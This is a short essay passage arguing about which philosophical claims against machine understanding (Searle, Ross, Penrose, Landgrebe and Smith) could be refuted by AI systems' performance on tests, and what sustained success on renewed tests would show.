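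Test scores can't refute Searle or Ross, because both allow that a machine's answers may be perfect. A machine's success at translation, chess and software repair doesn't refute Penrose's claim that the brain relies on noncomputable physics, because those tasks don't require it. But it does count against his expectation that a lack of understanding would show in conversation.

Landgrebe and Smith's view is easier to refute, and to their credit they accept this. They are confident that machines cannot stay reliable while the world keeps changing, and that nobody can design a test of this that companies won't learn to game. They think a 2025 study of "reasoning models" already supports them, but the models in it are more than a year old. If machines kept matching competent people for several years on the constantly renewed tests that Landgrebe and Smith call for, even on kinds of problem that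 no earlier test had contained, they would have to give up their prediction, and it would be hard to see what was left of the barrier.
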